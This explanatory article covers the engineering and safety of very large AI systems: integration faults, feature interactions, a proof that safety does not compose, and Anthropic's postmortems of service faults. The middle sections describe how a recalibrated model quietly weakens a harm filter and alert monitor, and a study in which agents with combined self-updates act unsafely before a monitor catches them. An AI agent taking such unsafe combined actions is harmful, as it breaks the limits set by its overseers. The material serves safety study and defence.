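# Building Very Large AI Systems Safely: Architecture, Integration and Safety Engineering

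## What a very large AI system is made of, and what size changes

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write text, produce code, analyse images or operate a computer, whereas older programs did one fixed job. The model is only one part of the system, though people often use the word for the whole. The system also includes the pipelines that prepare the model's training data, the code that trains it, the servers that run it, the tools it can use, and the filters and monitors meant to keep its use within bounds. Hundreds of people build these parts and keep changing them. Safety engineers, whose field developed around aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, have long studied how a system made of many parts can cause harm even when every part works.

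Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers write, while the model learns its behaviour from data. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that during training an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that the model picks up patterns nobody coded by hand. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars and describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

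### From raw data to a running service

Developers build such a system in stages, each of which supplies the next. The first stage, the data pipeline, takes in raw material such as web pages, books and program code, and removes duplicates and low-quality material. It then produces a training corpus by splitting what remains into tokens, the short pieces of text (a word, or part of one) that a model reads and writes.

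Pretraining starts with the corpus and an untrained network. The network repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training code adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. According to *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), this stage gives a model linguistic fluency and broad world knowledge. The result is a base model, in practice a very large file of weights, which can continue a text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

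Some developers of coding models now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2 among the examples, and describes the stage as training on hundreds of billions of tokens of long records of software work. Pretraining corpora contain almost no examples of a model acting as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools. The natural records of such work, such as whole code repositories and their histories, are often too long for pretraining. The paper also reports that base-model scores that take little compute, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text, did not reliably predict how good the model would be after the later stages, so the researchers gave each candidate the same further training and compared the results.

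Post-training turns the base model into something a customer can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations with good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, has eight stages in a fixed order. The first is fine-tuning. The next three use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions, and the three after that give the model practice with tools. The last uses human feedback to improve open-ended answers, which no program can check for correctness. Each stage starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and produces a changed one.

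The training examples for these stages come from many sources and must be made consistent. *ZGCM-1* (2026) converted every fine-tuning example to one common layout for messages and tool use, then discarded examples with a broken structure, a wrong answer or tool calls that did not match their results. It also removed examples that overlapped with the benchmarks, the standard tests later used to score the model, because a model that has seen the questions can get a high score from memory.

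Each checkpoint is evaluated, and people use the scores to decide whether to continue, go back or release. An evaluation is a repeatable test of behaviour, so its value depends on what the testers thought to include. *Rufus-Air* summarises each stage of its pipeline by the change in scores on the benchmarks that stage targeted. This shows whether a stage did what its designers wanted, but can miss what it made worse. A wider problem is that results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

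Serving software loads the finished weights onto specialised chips, takes in users' requests and sends back tokens. A frontier model is usually too large for one chip, so the software splits it across many and runs many requests together. A developer may also serve the same model on several kinds of chip. Each kind needs its own version of the low-level code that does the arithmetic, but users should notice no difference between them.

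The harness is the software between the running model and the outside world, and it gives the model its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. A language model only produces tokens. When those tokens form a tool call, such as a command to open a file, the harness carries out the command and returns the result to the model. Harnesses have grown large. In spring 2026 the AI developer Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its harness for programming work. Business Today's *'Biggest AI leak of 2026'?* (2026) reported that the leak contained over 500,000 lines of code in more than 1,900 files, but no model weights.

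Filters and monitors surround all this. A filter sits in the path of requests and answers and can block them. A monitor reads records and alerts people, or other software, when something looks wrong. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. What the monitors find goes back to the earlier stages, and a complaint from users may become training data a month later. *AI Application Operations* (2026), a framework for organisations that run such services, therefore treats data, model, serving and application as overlapping processes with a feedback loop.

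### Parts, joints and specifications

A component is any part of the system that engineers can build, test and replace separately, such as the model, a filter, a training job, or the router that sends each request to a server. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. The model is a learned component, and so are many filters and monitors.

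An interface is everything that one component may rely on from another, including data formats, timing and permissions. The common layout for messages and tool calls in *ZGCM-1* is part of an interface. The harness depends on this layout as much as the training code does, because the model tends to write tool calls in the format used in training. An engineer who reads only the harness code will not see where that format came from.

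Integration is the work of joining components into one system, and an integration fault is one that appears only once they are joined. Programmers have long known such faults in large systems. Frederick Brooks, who worked on IBM's System/360 computers in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "subtle bugs arise from unexpected interactions of debugged components". He estimated that producing a working component of a larger system costs at least three times as much as writing the program alone, because engineers must make it follow precise interfaces and test it in all expected combinations with other components. Making the program fit for other people to run and repair triples the cost again, to nine times the original. These figures are his rules of thumb, but the reason he gives for the cost of testing applies generally: the number of combinations grows much faster than the number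 of parts.

A specification is a written statement of what a component or system must and must not do, and under which conditions. Engineers can write one for ordinary code and check the code against it, but this is much harder for a learned component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the data specify what such a component should do, and that nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification always has gaps. Engineers have to assume that the component behaves sensibly between the examples it has seen, but sometimes it does not. One image classifier told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background, a rule that nobody wrote but that was consistent with the training pictures.

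A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to harm. For example, an AI agent with standing permission to delete a customer's records is a hazard even on days when it deletes nothing. Composition means inferring a property of the whole from the properties of the parts and the way they are joined. This is easy for some properties, such as the weight of an aircraft, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. Safety does not add up like that, so anyone who builds or approves a frontier AI system needs to know when confidence in the parts justifies confidence in the whole.

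Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think much of the AI field focuses on the wrong problem. They observe that as AI makes up more of a system, developers shift their effort from using AI safely to making the AI itself safe. They would instead treat the model as an untrusted box, check it from outside, and look for failures caused by the complexity of the whole system as well as by faulty parts. They acknowledge that when a language model performs most of a system's functions, the outside check will probably need AI too, which makes the checker another learned component with many gaps in its specification. Theirs is a short position paper without experiments, and its claim that "aligning" opaque models is intractable is stronger than the argument needs.

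### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opens *Engineering a Safer World* by arguing that very reliable parts do not necessarily make a safe system. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

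Her example of reliable parts in an unsafe design is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

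Conversely, a part can fail often without causing harm. Suppose a content filter crashes several times a day, and the serving software refuses every request until the filter restarts. The crashes let nothing harmful through. If an engineer, under pressure to keep the service available, changes the software to let requests pass unfiltered during a crash, the service becomes more reliable but less safe. Leveson describes the general choice between retreating to a safe state and continuing to pursue the system's objectives at a higher risk.

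In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she says engineers came to treat the two properties as one because they could exhaustively test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past and remove the design errors before use. Only broken parts and operator mistakes remained as causes of accidents. Software ended that, because nobody can test a large program exhaustively.

Learned components make this problem worse. Leveson defines failure as not meeting a requirement, so brakes that a driver applies too late have not failed. A learned component's specification has gaps, and a model's bad answer to an input nobody thought about may break no written requirement, in which case it would not count as a failure. A model's reliability figure therefore describes only the cases in some test set, and its meaning outside them is uncertain.

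### What size changes

A group of n people has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, since each person can pair with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Ten engineers make 45 pairs and three hundred make 44,850, so a staff thirty times larger has nearly a thousand times as many pairs who might need to talk.

No organisation uses every possible channel. Northeastern University's *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a course note, lists the usual remedies: smaller subprojects, specialised roles, and managers who speak for their groups. If the 300 engineers are split into thirty teams of ten, with everyone talking within their team and only the team leads talking across teams, the number of channels falls to 1,785. The other 43,065 pairs of engineers have no direct channel. An engineer who changes a data format may never speak to the engineer whose monitor depends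 on it, and unless somebody has written the dependency down, neither may know it exists.

Written procedures do not fully replace talk, either. Kraut and Streeter, of the telecommunications company Bellcore, surveyed 65 software projects and found that informal communication was necessary for coordination. Staff got much of their information directly from other people. They thought their projects used formal tracking procedures more than they were worth, and underused personal contact beyond the immediate group. Projects with much technical uncertainty and many interdependent parts, both typical of frontier AI development, were the worst informed and worst coordinated.

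Adding people to a project also takes time. Brooks gives an example in *The Mythical Man-Month* of a twelve-person-month task assigned to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone a month late. If only that first part was harder than expected, nine person-months of work remain with two months left. That requires four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the original three must train them, so for a month the trainer and the two newcomers do work that was not in the estimate. The team also has to divide the task again, from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. At the end of the third month, five trained people have one month left to do well over seven person-months of work, so the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

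This leads to Brooks's Law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduces it with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", which is a fair caveat. He made up the example to show a mechanism, so it isn't evidence of how often real projects go this way. The law also doesn't apply to work that people can divide without talking to each other, such as picking cotton.

Brooks also estimated how long a small team would have needed to build OS/360, the operating system for IBM's computers. The actual project took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people at the peak. He assumed ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and allowed them another factor of seven because so small a group spends little time on communication. They would still have needed about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete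 when they finished. Very large systems therefore need many people, despite the coordination problem this creates.

They also produce more than anyone can keep in mind. A person who gave ten seconds to each line of a 500,000-line harness would need about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time reading, and colleagues and, increasingly, AI agents would be rewriting the early files before she reached the late ones. She would still know nothing about the weights, which contain no lines to read. Leveson defines complexity as "intellectual unmanageability". Size alone need not make a system unmanageable, though. An air traffic controller can work safely without a picture of the whole airspace. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits the safety record of air traffic control to the deliberate division of the airspace into sectors,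 with few and carefully controlled handovers between them.

That division is an example of explicit architecture, meaning written decisions about what the parts are and how they may depend on each other. Brooks uses "architecture" more narrowly, to mean everything that a user needs to know. A clock's architecture is its face, hands and winding knob, and a child who has learned them can read a wristwatch or a church tower. The mechanism inside the case is implementation, and a clockmaker can change it without affecting how the child reads the clock. Brooks wanted one person, or very few, to settle the architecture while many others built to it. He thought a system should leave out good features rather than collect ideas that do not fit together. By his account, this method worked well on the System/360 computers, and OS/360 suffered because it was not used there.

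A system without such decisions still has a structure, which accumulates over time. Brooks describes cathedrals where each generation of builders improved on the last, leaving a Norman transept joined to a Gothic nave. He blames similar disunity in software on dividing the design among many people. The result often copies the organisation chart, a tendency known as Conway's law. Suppose an engineer writes a script to tidy the training examples for one model. Two other projects use its output because it is convenient, and a monitor comes to depend on an oddity in how the script marks tool calls. Nobody decided that three projects and a safeguard should depend on the script, so its owner has no document showing whom to warn when she corrects the oddity.

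## Why checking each component is not enough

Suppose a system needs all 200 of its components to work. Each works on 99.9% of days, and their failures are independent. The chance that all of them work on a given day is 0.999^200, or about 0.82. Something is broken on nearly one day in five, even though each component would seem excellent if inspected alone. For the whole system to work on 99.9% of days, engineers would have to cut each component's failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 200,000.

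Real failures are rarely independent. Components that share a data centre or a code library tend to fail on the same days, so the system is down on fewer days than it would be if failures were independent. If a system needs all 200 of its components and each works on 99.9% of days, it would be down on 0.1% of days if they always failed together and on 20% if no two ever failed on the same day. The true figure lies between these, and engineers can improve it with better parts, spares, or a design that needs fewer parts.

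Unsafe combinations of working parts are a harder problem, because calculating a system's reliability from that of its components assumes that the system works whenever they all do. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both met their requirements. An engineer who entered 100% reliability for both would have predicted a safe landing. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell whether each component works, which is doubtful for a learned component with gaps in its specification.

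### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google gave an early account of what this means for machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is an older programming metaphor for the future maintenance a team takes on when it builds something quickly. They argued that learned components have all the technical debt of ordinary code, plus some of their own that is hard to detect because it exists at the level of the system rather than the code.

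The first of these debts is entanglement. Training sets the weight a model gives each input based on all the others, so changing one input and retraining may change the weights on the rest. Changing the training data or the training settings may have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Improving one model can make a system worse even when its models are separate. For example, three classifiers might decide 100 cases by majority vote. Each is wrong on ten cases, but no two are wrong on the same case, so the vote is always right. An engineer then improves the first classifier until it is wrong on only five cases, all of which the second also gets wrong. The first classifier's error rate has halved, but the vote is now wrong on five cases.

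Another debt comes from undeclared consumers. These are systems that use a model's output without the model owners' knowledge, like the projects that relied on the data-tidying script in the earlier example. Access restrictions help because anyone who wants to use the output has to ask first.

Feedback loops arise when a model influences the data it is later trained on. For example, when a filter blocks a request, reviewers never see how the main model would have answered, so the filter's next version is trained without that answer. Two systems can also influence each other through their users. If one system chooses the products on a shopping page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving the first changes which reviews people click on.

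Glue code is the code that moves data into and out of a general-purpose package. Sculley and colleagues thought it might make up at least 95% of the code in a mature machine-learning system. Glue code tends to tie a system to the peculiarities of one package, which makes alternatives harder to try.

The paper draws on years of experience at one company but measures none of these effects, so it explains how these problems arise but not how often. The next section covers Anthropic's postmortems of faults in its own service, which give more detail on particular cases.

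### A filter that breaks when nobody touches it

One mechanism Sculley and colleagues list is a fixed threshold in a changing system. A made-up example shows how this can disable a safeguard. A model gives every request a harm score between 0 and 1, and a filter blocks requests that score 0.80 or more. The team chose 0.80 after trying several values on test requests. At that threshold, the filter caught 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and blocked few harmless ones.

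The model is overconfident, however, and gives scores too close to 0 or 1. Some months later, its owners retrain it on fresh data, which fixes this. The odds for a request are its score divided by one minus the score, so a score of 0.80 has odds of 4. Suppose the retrained model gives each request the square root of its old odds.

| Old score | Old odds | New odds | New score | Blocked at 0.80? |
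|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | no longer |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | no longer |
| 0.94 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | yes, just |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 | 0.91 | yes |

The model still ranks requests in the same order, so it does as well as before on a test of how well it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It does better on a test of whether its scores match real frequencies. The filter also passes its own test, because it still blocks everything that scores 0.80 or more. But if 250 of the 950 harmful requests it used to catch had old scores between 0.80 and 0.94, those requests now score below 0.80, so the filter catches only 700 and misses 300 instead of 50.

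Suppose also that another team has built a monitor that alerts staff when many requests score above 0.90. Under the new scoring, a request counts only if it would previously have scored almost 0.99 or higher. Alerts become rarer as more harmful requests get through, and staff may mistake this for an improvement.

Sculley and colleagues suggest choosing a new threshold from held-out data whenever the model changes, which would give 0.67 here. They also recommend monitoring the live system, such as by comparing how often the model predicts each label with how often that label turns out to be right. But the model's owners can reset the thresholds only if they know that the filter and the monitor exist.

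### An older problem in software

Later work supports the claim that improving one component can make the system worse. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a photo-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. One model lists the objects in a picture, a second writes 500 plausible sentences from the list, and a third picks the sentence that best fits the picture. For a photograph of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the first model wrongly listed a computer, and the caption read "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When the researchers corrected the list by hand, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear, though no person was on the list.

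Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the corrected list put more emphasis on the glasses, and that the second model had probably learned that people wear glasses more often than teddy bears do. One photograph is enough to refute the assumption that improving a component always improves the system, but it cannot show how common such reversals are.

One explanation is that the components lack specifications. In a program that computes taxes, each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so an engineer can find the component at fault. Correcting it never makes the system less correct, though it may expose another bug. There is no such standard for a caption, and engineers can't determine how accurate a combination of models will be from each model's accuracy score.

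Sculley and colleagues presented the erosion of boundaries between components as an effect of machine learning on software. Kästner and colleagues agree that learned components make the problem worse, but deny that it is fundamentally new, because ordinary software also has vague or mistaken specifications and components that interact unexpectedly. Telephone engineers had already encountered such interactions, which they called the feature interaction problem.

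Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, so a telephone system consists of a basic service with features added. Turner and Magill's *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (2013) gives the standard example. A subscriber has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy, and someone rings while she is on the phone. Call waiting should hold the new call, but call forwarding should send it elsewhere. Each feature works by itself, and separate teams may have designed and tested them.

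Writing a better specification for each component is hard because it requires some knowledge of what else will be in the system. Kästner and colleagues describe two blog add-ons, one that replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley add-on runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. The developer of the weather add-on could specify that it must receive the original text, but then nobody could use it after another add-on. If she allows for any earlier change, she can promise nothing about the result. To promise anything useful, she has to name the changes she allows for.

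It is less clear how often such interactions happen in practice. The position paper *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* says that methods for modelling and detecting them have improved, but that too little is known about which kinds occur in real systems.

Larger components come with larger assumptions about the rest of the system. In *Architectural Mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) describe building a design tool called Aesop from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for user interfaces and two systems for communication between programs. Other projects had used all four successfully, and the packages seemed to work in initial tests. The team expected to join them in six months with one person-year of work. It took two years and nearly five person-years, and the first prototype was slow and hard to maintain.

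The team attributed almost all the trouble to conflicting assumptions about the system around each package, which they called architectural mismatch. Three of the packages contained a loop that waited for events and controlled what the program did next, and these loops were incompatible. The database was built for tools that worked independently. While one tool was changing a design, the database locked the others out to prevent conflicting changes. But in Aesop, a tool could call another halfway through a change. The second tool would then wait for the lock while the first waited for the second, so neither could continue, even though the lock was working as its designers intended.

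Garlan and colleagues recommended that developers write such assumptions down, but noted that engineers had no established way to describe them. The researchers later revisited the subject and found that mismatch was still an important concern, even though software had changed dramatically.

### A proof with three capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) formalizes a simple version of the problem. It describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form "a system with all of these capabilities also gains that one". The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is the set reached by applying every rule whose conditions are met, adding the results to A, and repeating until nothing new appears. Some capabilities are forbidden, and A counts as safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

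Let agent 1 have capability *a*, reading patients' medical records, and let agent 2 have capability *b*, sending messages outside the hospital. The only rule is that *a* and *b* together yield *f*, disclosing records to outsiders, which is forbidden. The proof consists of working out three closures:

- cl({*a*}) = {*a*}, so agent 1 is safe alone.
- cl({*b*}) = {*b*}, so agent 2 is safe alone.
- cl({*a*, *b*}) = {*a*, *b*, *f*}, so the pair is unsafe.

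Engineers often draw dependencies as a graph of pairwise links, which would miss this. An arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough by itself to give the second. Every route to *f* therefore starts from a single capability that some agent already has, so if two agents can reach *f* together, one of them could reach it alone. Such a graph cannot represent the rule in the example, which requires both *a* and *b*. An engineer who draws no arrow to *f* will conclude that the pair is safe, and one who draws arrows from both *a* and *b* will conclude that each agent is dangerous by itself.

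Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, where a single link can start from several capabilities. He acknowledges that an ordinary graph can do the same with an artificial node for "*a* and *b*". Either way, someone must first notice that the combination matters. Testing agents in pairs can still be useful despite the theorem, because a test with both agents running could reveal this danger. If *f* needed three capabilities, each held by a different agent, the testers would have to run all three agents together.

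Spera concludes from this that checking components individually and then joining them gives no formal guarantee that the whole system is safe, however carefully the components are designed. This is correct for an unconditional guarantee of the form "each part is safe, so any combination of them is safe", because a single counterexample refutes it. Conditional guarantees are still possible. For example, the hospital can establish that agent 2 is safe as long as nothing it works with can read medical records. Assume-guarantee contracts, explained in a later section, are a systematic way of writing such conditions.

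Spera's paper gives a conditional guarantee. A group of agents is safe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain no minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. The hospital has only one such set, {*a*, *b*}, so the check is trivial. A large system may have far too many to list. If a forbidden capability has 20 requirements, with two ways to meet each, there are 2^20 minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million.

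Two of the paper's other theorems are wrong. According to the first, returns diminish, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller one within it. In the counterexample, though, *a* adds one capability to an empty set but two, *a* and *f*, to a set that contains *b*. A computer can quickly decide whether a given set is minimal unsafe by computing the closure of the whole set and then the closure with each member left out in turn, but the second theorem classifies this problem as computationally hard. The hard part is finding all such sets. Neither mistake affects the three-capability proof.

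Spera calls his counterexample "intentionally minimal" and notes that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. He works for Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers his methods. Of his 900 records of agents using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one earlier capability. Two further datasets were still pending. The figure shows that such dependencies are common, but most of them are harmless, as when a travel agent needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight.

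### An experiment with harnesses that change themselves

Some agents now update their own harness as they work by saving lessons to memory, revising their instructions, writing reusable procedures (skills) and adding tools. The model's weights stay fixed. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether updates that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

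They give an example in which neither update is faulty. An update to the instructions adds Bob to an authorised group, whose members may use any listed bank account. An update to memory adds a new account to the list. Neither update alone lets Bob use the new account, but both together do. This has the same structure as Spera's theorem, with the two updates in place of the two agents.

Zhang and colleagues gave one agent a shared harness and used a published method to generate updates for each part of it. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Nobody designed the updates to cause harm. The researchers tested the updates in pairs, running each request with neither update, each one alone, and both. A pair was eligible only if the agent was safe with neither update, and both stayed safe and completed its task with each one alone. They counted a failure when the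 agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of the run indicated that the combination was responsible.

The study used three existing benchmarks in which an agent acts in a simulated environment. The last column of the table shows the failures that remained after the researchers added their own monitor.

| Benchmark | Pairs tried | Eligible | Failed together | Failed despite the monitor |
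|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 1 |

They then looked for failures that needed three updates, considering only triples in which every single update and every pair had been safe. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 eligible triples failed, and on Agent Security Bench, 3 of 578 did. Testing every pair would have missed all 18 failures.

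These percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents fail, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The 60 AgentDojo requests are variations on one task, calculating a refund, combined with one memory update, nine instruction updates and one tool. The 22 failures may therefore come from a few conflicts that recur in different wording. Agent-SafetyBench had 2 failures in 11 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the failure rate.

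Chance is another possible explanation. The paper does not mention repeated runs of the same configuration, and a language model can act differently on a second attempt. An agent that misused a tool at random in 1.5% of runs could produce a rate like the one on Agent Security Bench even if the updates did not interact. The researchers' inspection of the records makes this less likely, but repeated runs would be a better test. The study shows that checks on separate updates can miss unsafe combinations in agents of this kind, but it does not show how a stronger model would behave.

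Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If three parts of the harness each hold 50 saved items, there are 7,500 pairs and 125,000 triples of items from different parts. Adding one item creates 2,600 new combinations. Combinatorial testing, covered in a later section, can reduce the number of tests, but the harness may change again before the tests finish.

Zhang and colleagues' monitor checks for safety when a combination of saved items comes into use. It keeps a hypergraph of these items, with links between those that might affect each other. When an update adds an item, the software looks at nearby parts of the hypergraph and proposes new links, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. The monitor tracks which items are active while the agent works. Once every item in a link is active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and blocks it if it is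 unsafe.

On AgentDojo, the monitor sent about a third of the actions to the checker and left 2 failures, compared with 1 when the checker examined every action. It added 32.5 seconds per task instead of 103.9. Two published methods that test updates before accepting them left 6 and 8 failures. When the monitor searched a wider part of the hypergraph, it caught no more failures but took about 50 seconds per task.

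Telephone engineers have studied a similar idea. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) lists online techniques, which deal with conflicts while the system is running, among the field's three main lines of research. Such a technique needs a rule for recognising a conflict. Zhang and colleagues' checker used the benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, which was also used to judge whether the agent had failed. Developers of a deployed system would have to write their own definition of unsafe behaviour, and the quality of the checker would depend on it. The monitor can also miss a combination altogether if the smaller language model wrongly discards the link.

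## Two postmortems of a deployed AI service

Zhang and colleagues studied an agent in simulation. Anthropic has published two detailed postmortems of faults in the service that runs its Claude models for millions of users. A postmortem records what went wrong, why the team took so long to find it and what they will change.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the noticeably worse answers some users got in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, covers seven weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the programming harness. Anthropic traced both problems to the software and settings around the models, not to the weights.

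### Misrouted requests and stray Thai characters

Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's Claude API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic's engineers have to check every change to the serving software on each platform and in each configuration.

In August 2025, engineers were preparing some servers for a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. On 5 August, the router began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to these long-context servers, where they got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine, unrelated change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short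 requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The share of requests a fault affects can be a poor guide to how many people notice it. If the router had misrouted 0.8% of requests at random, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one bad answer. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers while others got none, so customers could honestly have disagreed about whether anything was wrong. Misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

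On 25 August, engineers deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Of the three faults that summer, it most resembles an ordinary defect in a single component, and undoing the change fixed it.

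In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Willison quoted an early notice in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of trouble with Opus 4.1 over the same dates. He thought the case notable because complaints that a model has become worse often turn out to be unfounded. Such faults last partly because the first true reports look just like the usual false ones.

### A workaround that hid another fault

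The remaining fault of 2025 was in the code that chooses each token. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random, with likely tokens picked more often. Tens of thousands of the possible tokens are very unlikely, and picking one of them can produce nonsense. Top-p sampling removes most of them by sorting the tokens from most to least likely, adding up their probabilities until the total reaches a threshold p, and discarding the rest. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and p is 0.9, the first three tokens stay, because the first two add up to only 0.85. Anthropic typically sets p at 0.99 or 0.999. Top-k sampling instead keeps a fixed number, k, of the most likely tokens.

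Sorting tokens by probability is awkward when a model is spread over tens of chips, because each chip holds only some of the probabilities. Anthropic therefore used a fast, approximate top-k operation to find the most likely tokens.

In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is, and at zero the software should always choose the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for this case.

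The underlying problem was mixed numerical precision. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that handled them works natively in 32 bits, and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, was allowed to convert some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most likely token were comparing slightly different numbers. Suppose one operation, working in 32 bits, calculates the highest probability as 0.4007. The nearest 16-bit number is about 0.4004. If another operation then keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4007, it discards the most likely token.

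By 11 August 2025, the engineers had a small program that reproduced the mismatch, and they knew that the compiler's default setting allowed it. Later that month, they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the precision problem, and they removed the December workaround because it no longer seemed necessary.

Anthropic's postmortem gives two dates for this deployment, 25 August in its summary of the fault and 26 August in its detailed account. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records effects from 26 August, which makes the later date more likely.

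Removing the workaround exposed a deeper fault, which was surprising given how approximate top-k is supposed to work. In *TPU-KNN*, Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022) describe the algorithm, which they developed at Google. It divides the candidates into bins, keeps only the highest value in each bin, and then sorts the survivors exactly. A high value is lost only if it shares a bin with a higher one. Recall is the share of the true top k that the result contains, and with L bins the expected recall is at least ((L−1)/L)^(k−1). The documentation of JAX, the programming library that offers the operation, gives a default recall target of 0.95. To find the 40 most likely tokens at that target, the formula requires 761 bins, and on average at least 38 of the 40 survive.

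The most likely token can never be lost this way, because it has the highest value in its bin. Anthropic had accepted the approximation because it expected any errors to affect only unlikely tokens. But the compiled version had a bug, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results, sometimes omitting the most likely token. The December workaround had accidentally hidden the bug.

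A test that measured only recall could have missed it. A result that lacks only the most likely of 40 tokens has a recall of 97.5%, comfortably above the target. Recall gives every token equal weight, although losing the most likely one does far more damage than losing the fortieth.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, but on TPUs its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on the small model Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. The engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution.

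Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation after finding that it no longer carried the heavy performance penalty that had once ruled it out. The switch may slightly change which tokens are included near the top-p threshold, and Anthropic advised that in rare cases customers might benefit from choosing a new value of p.

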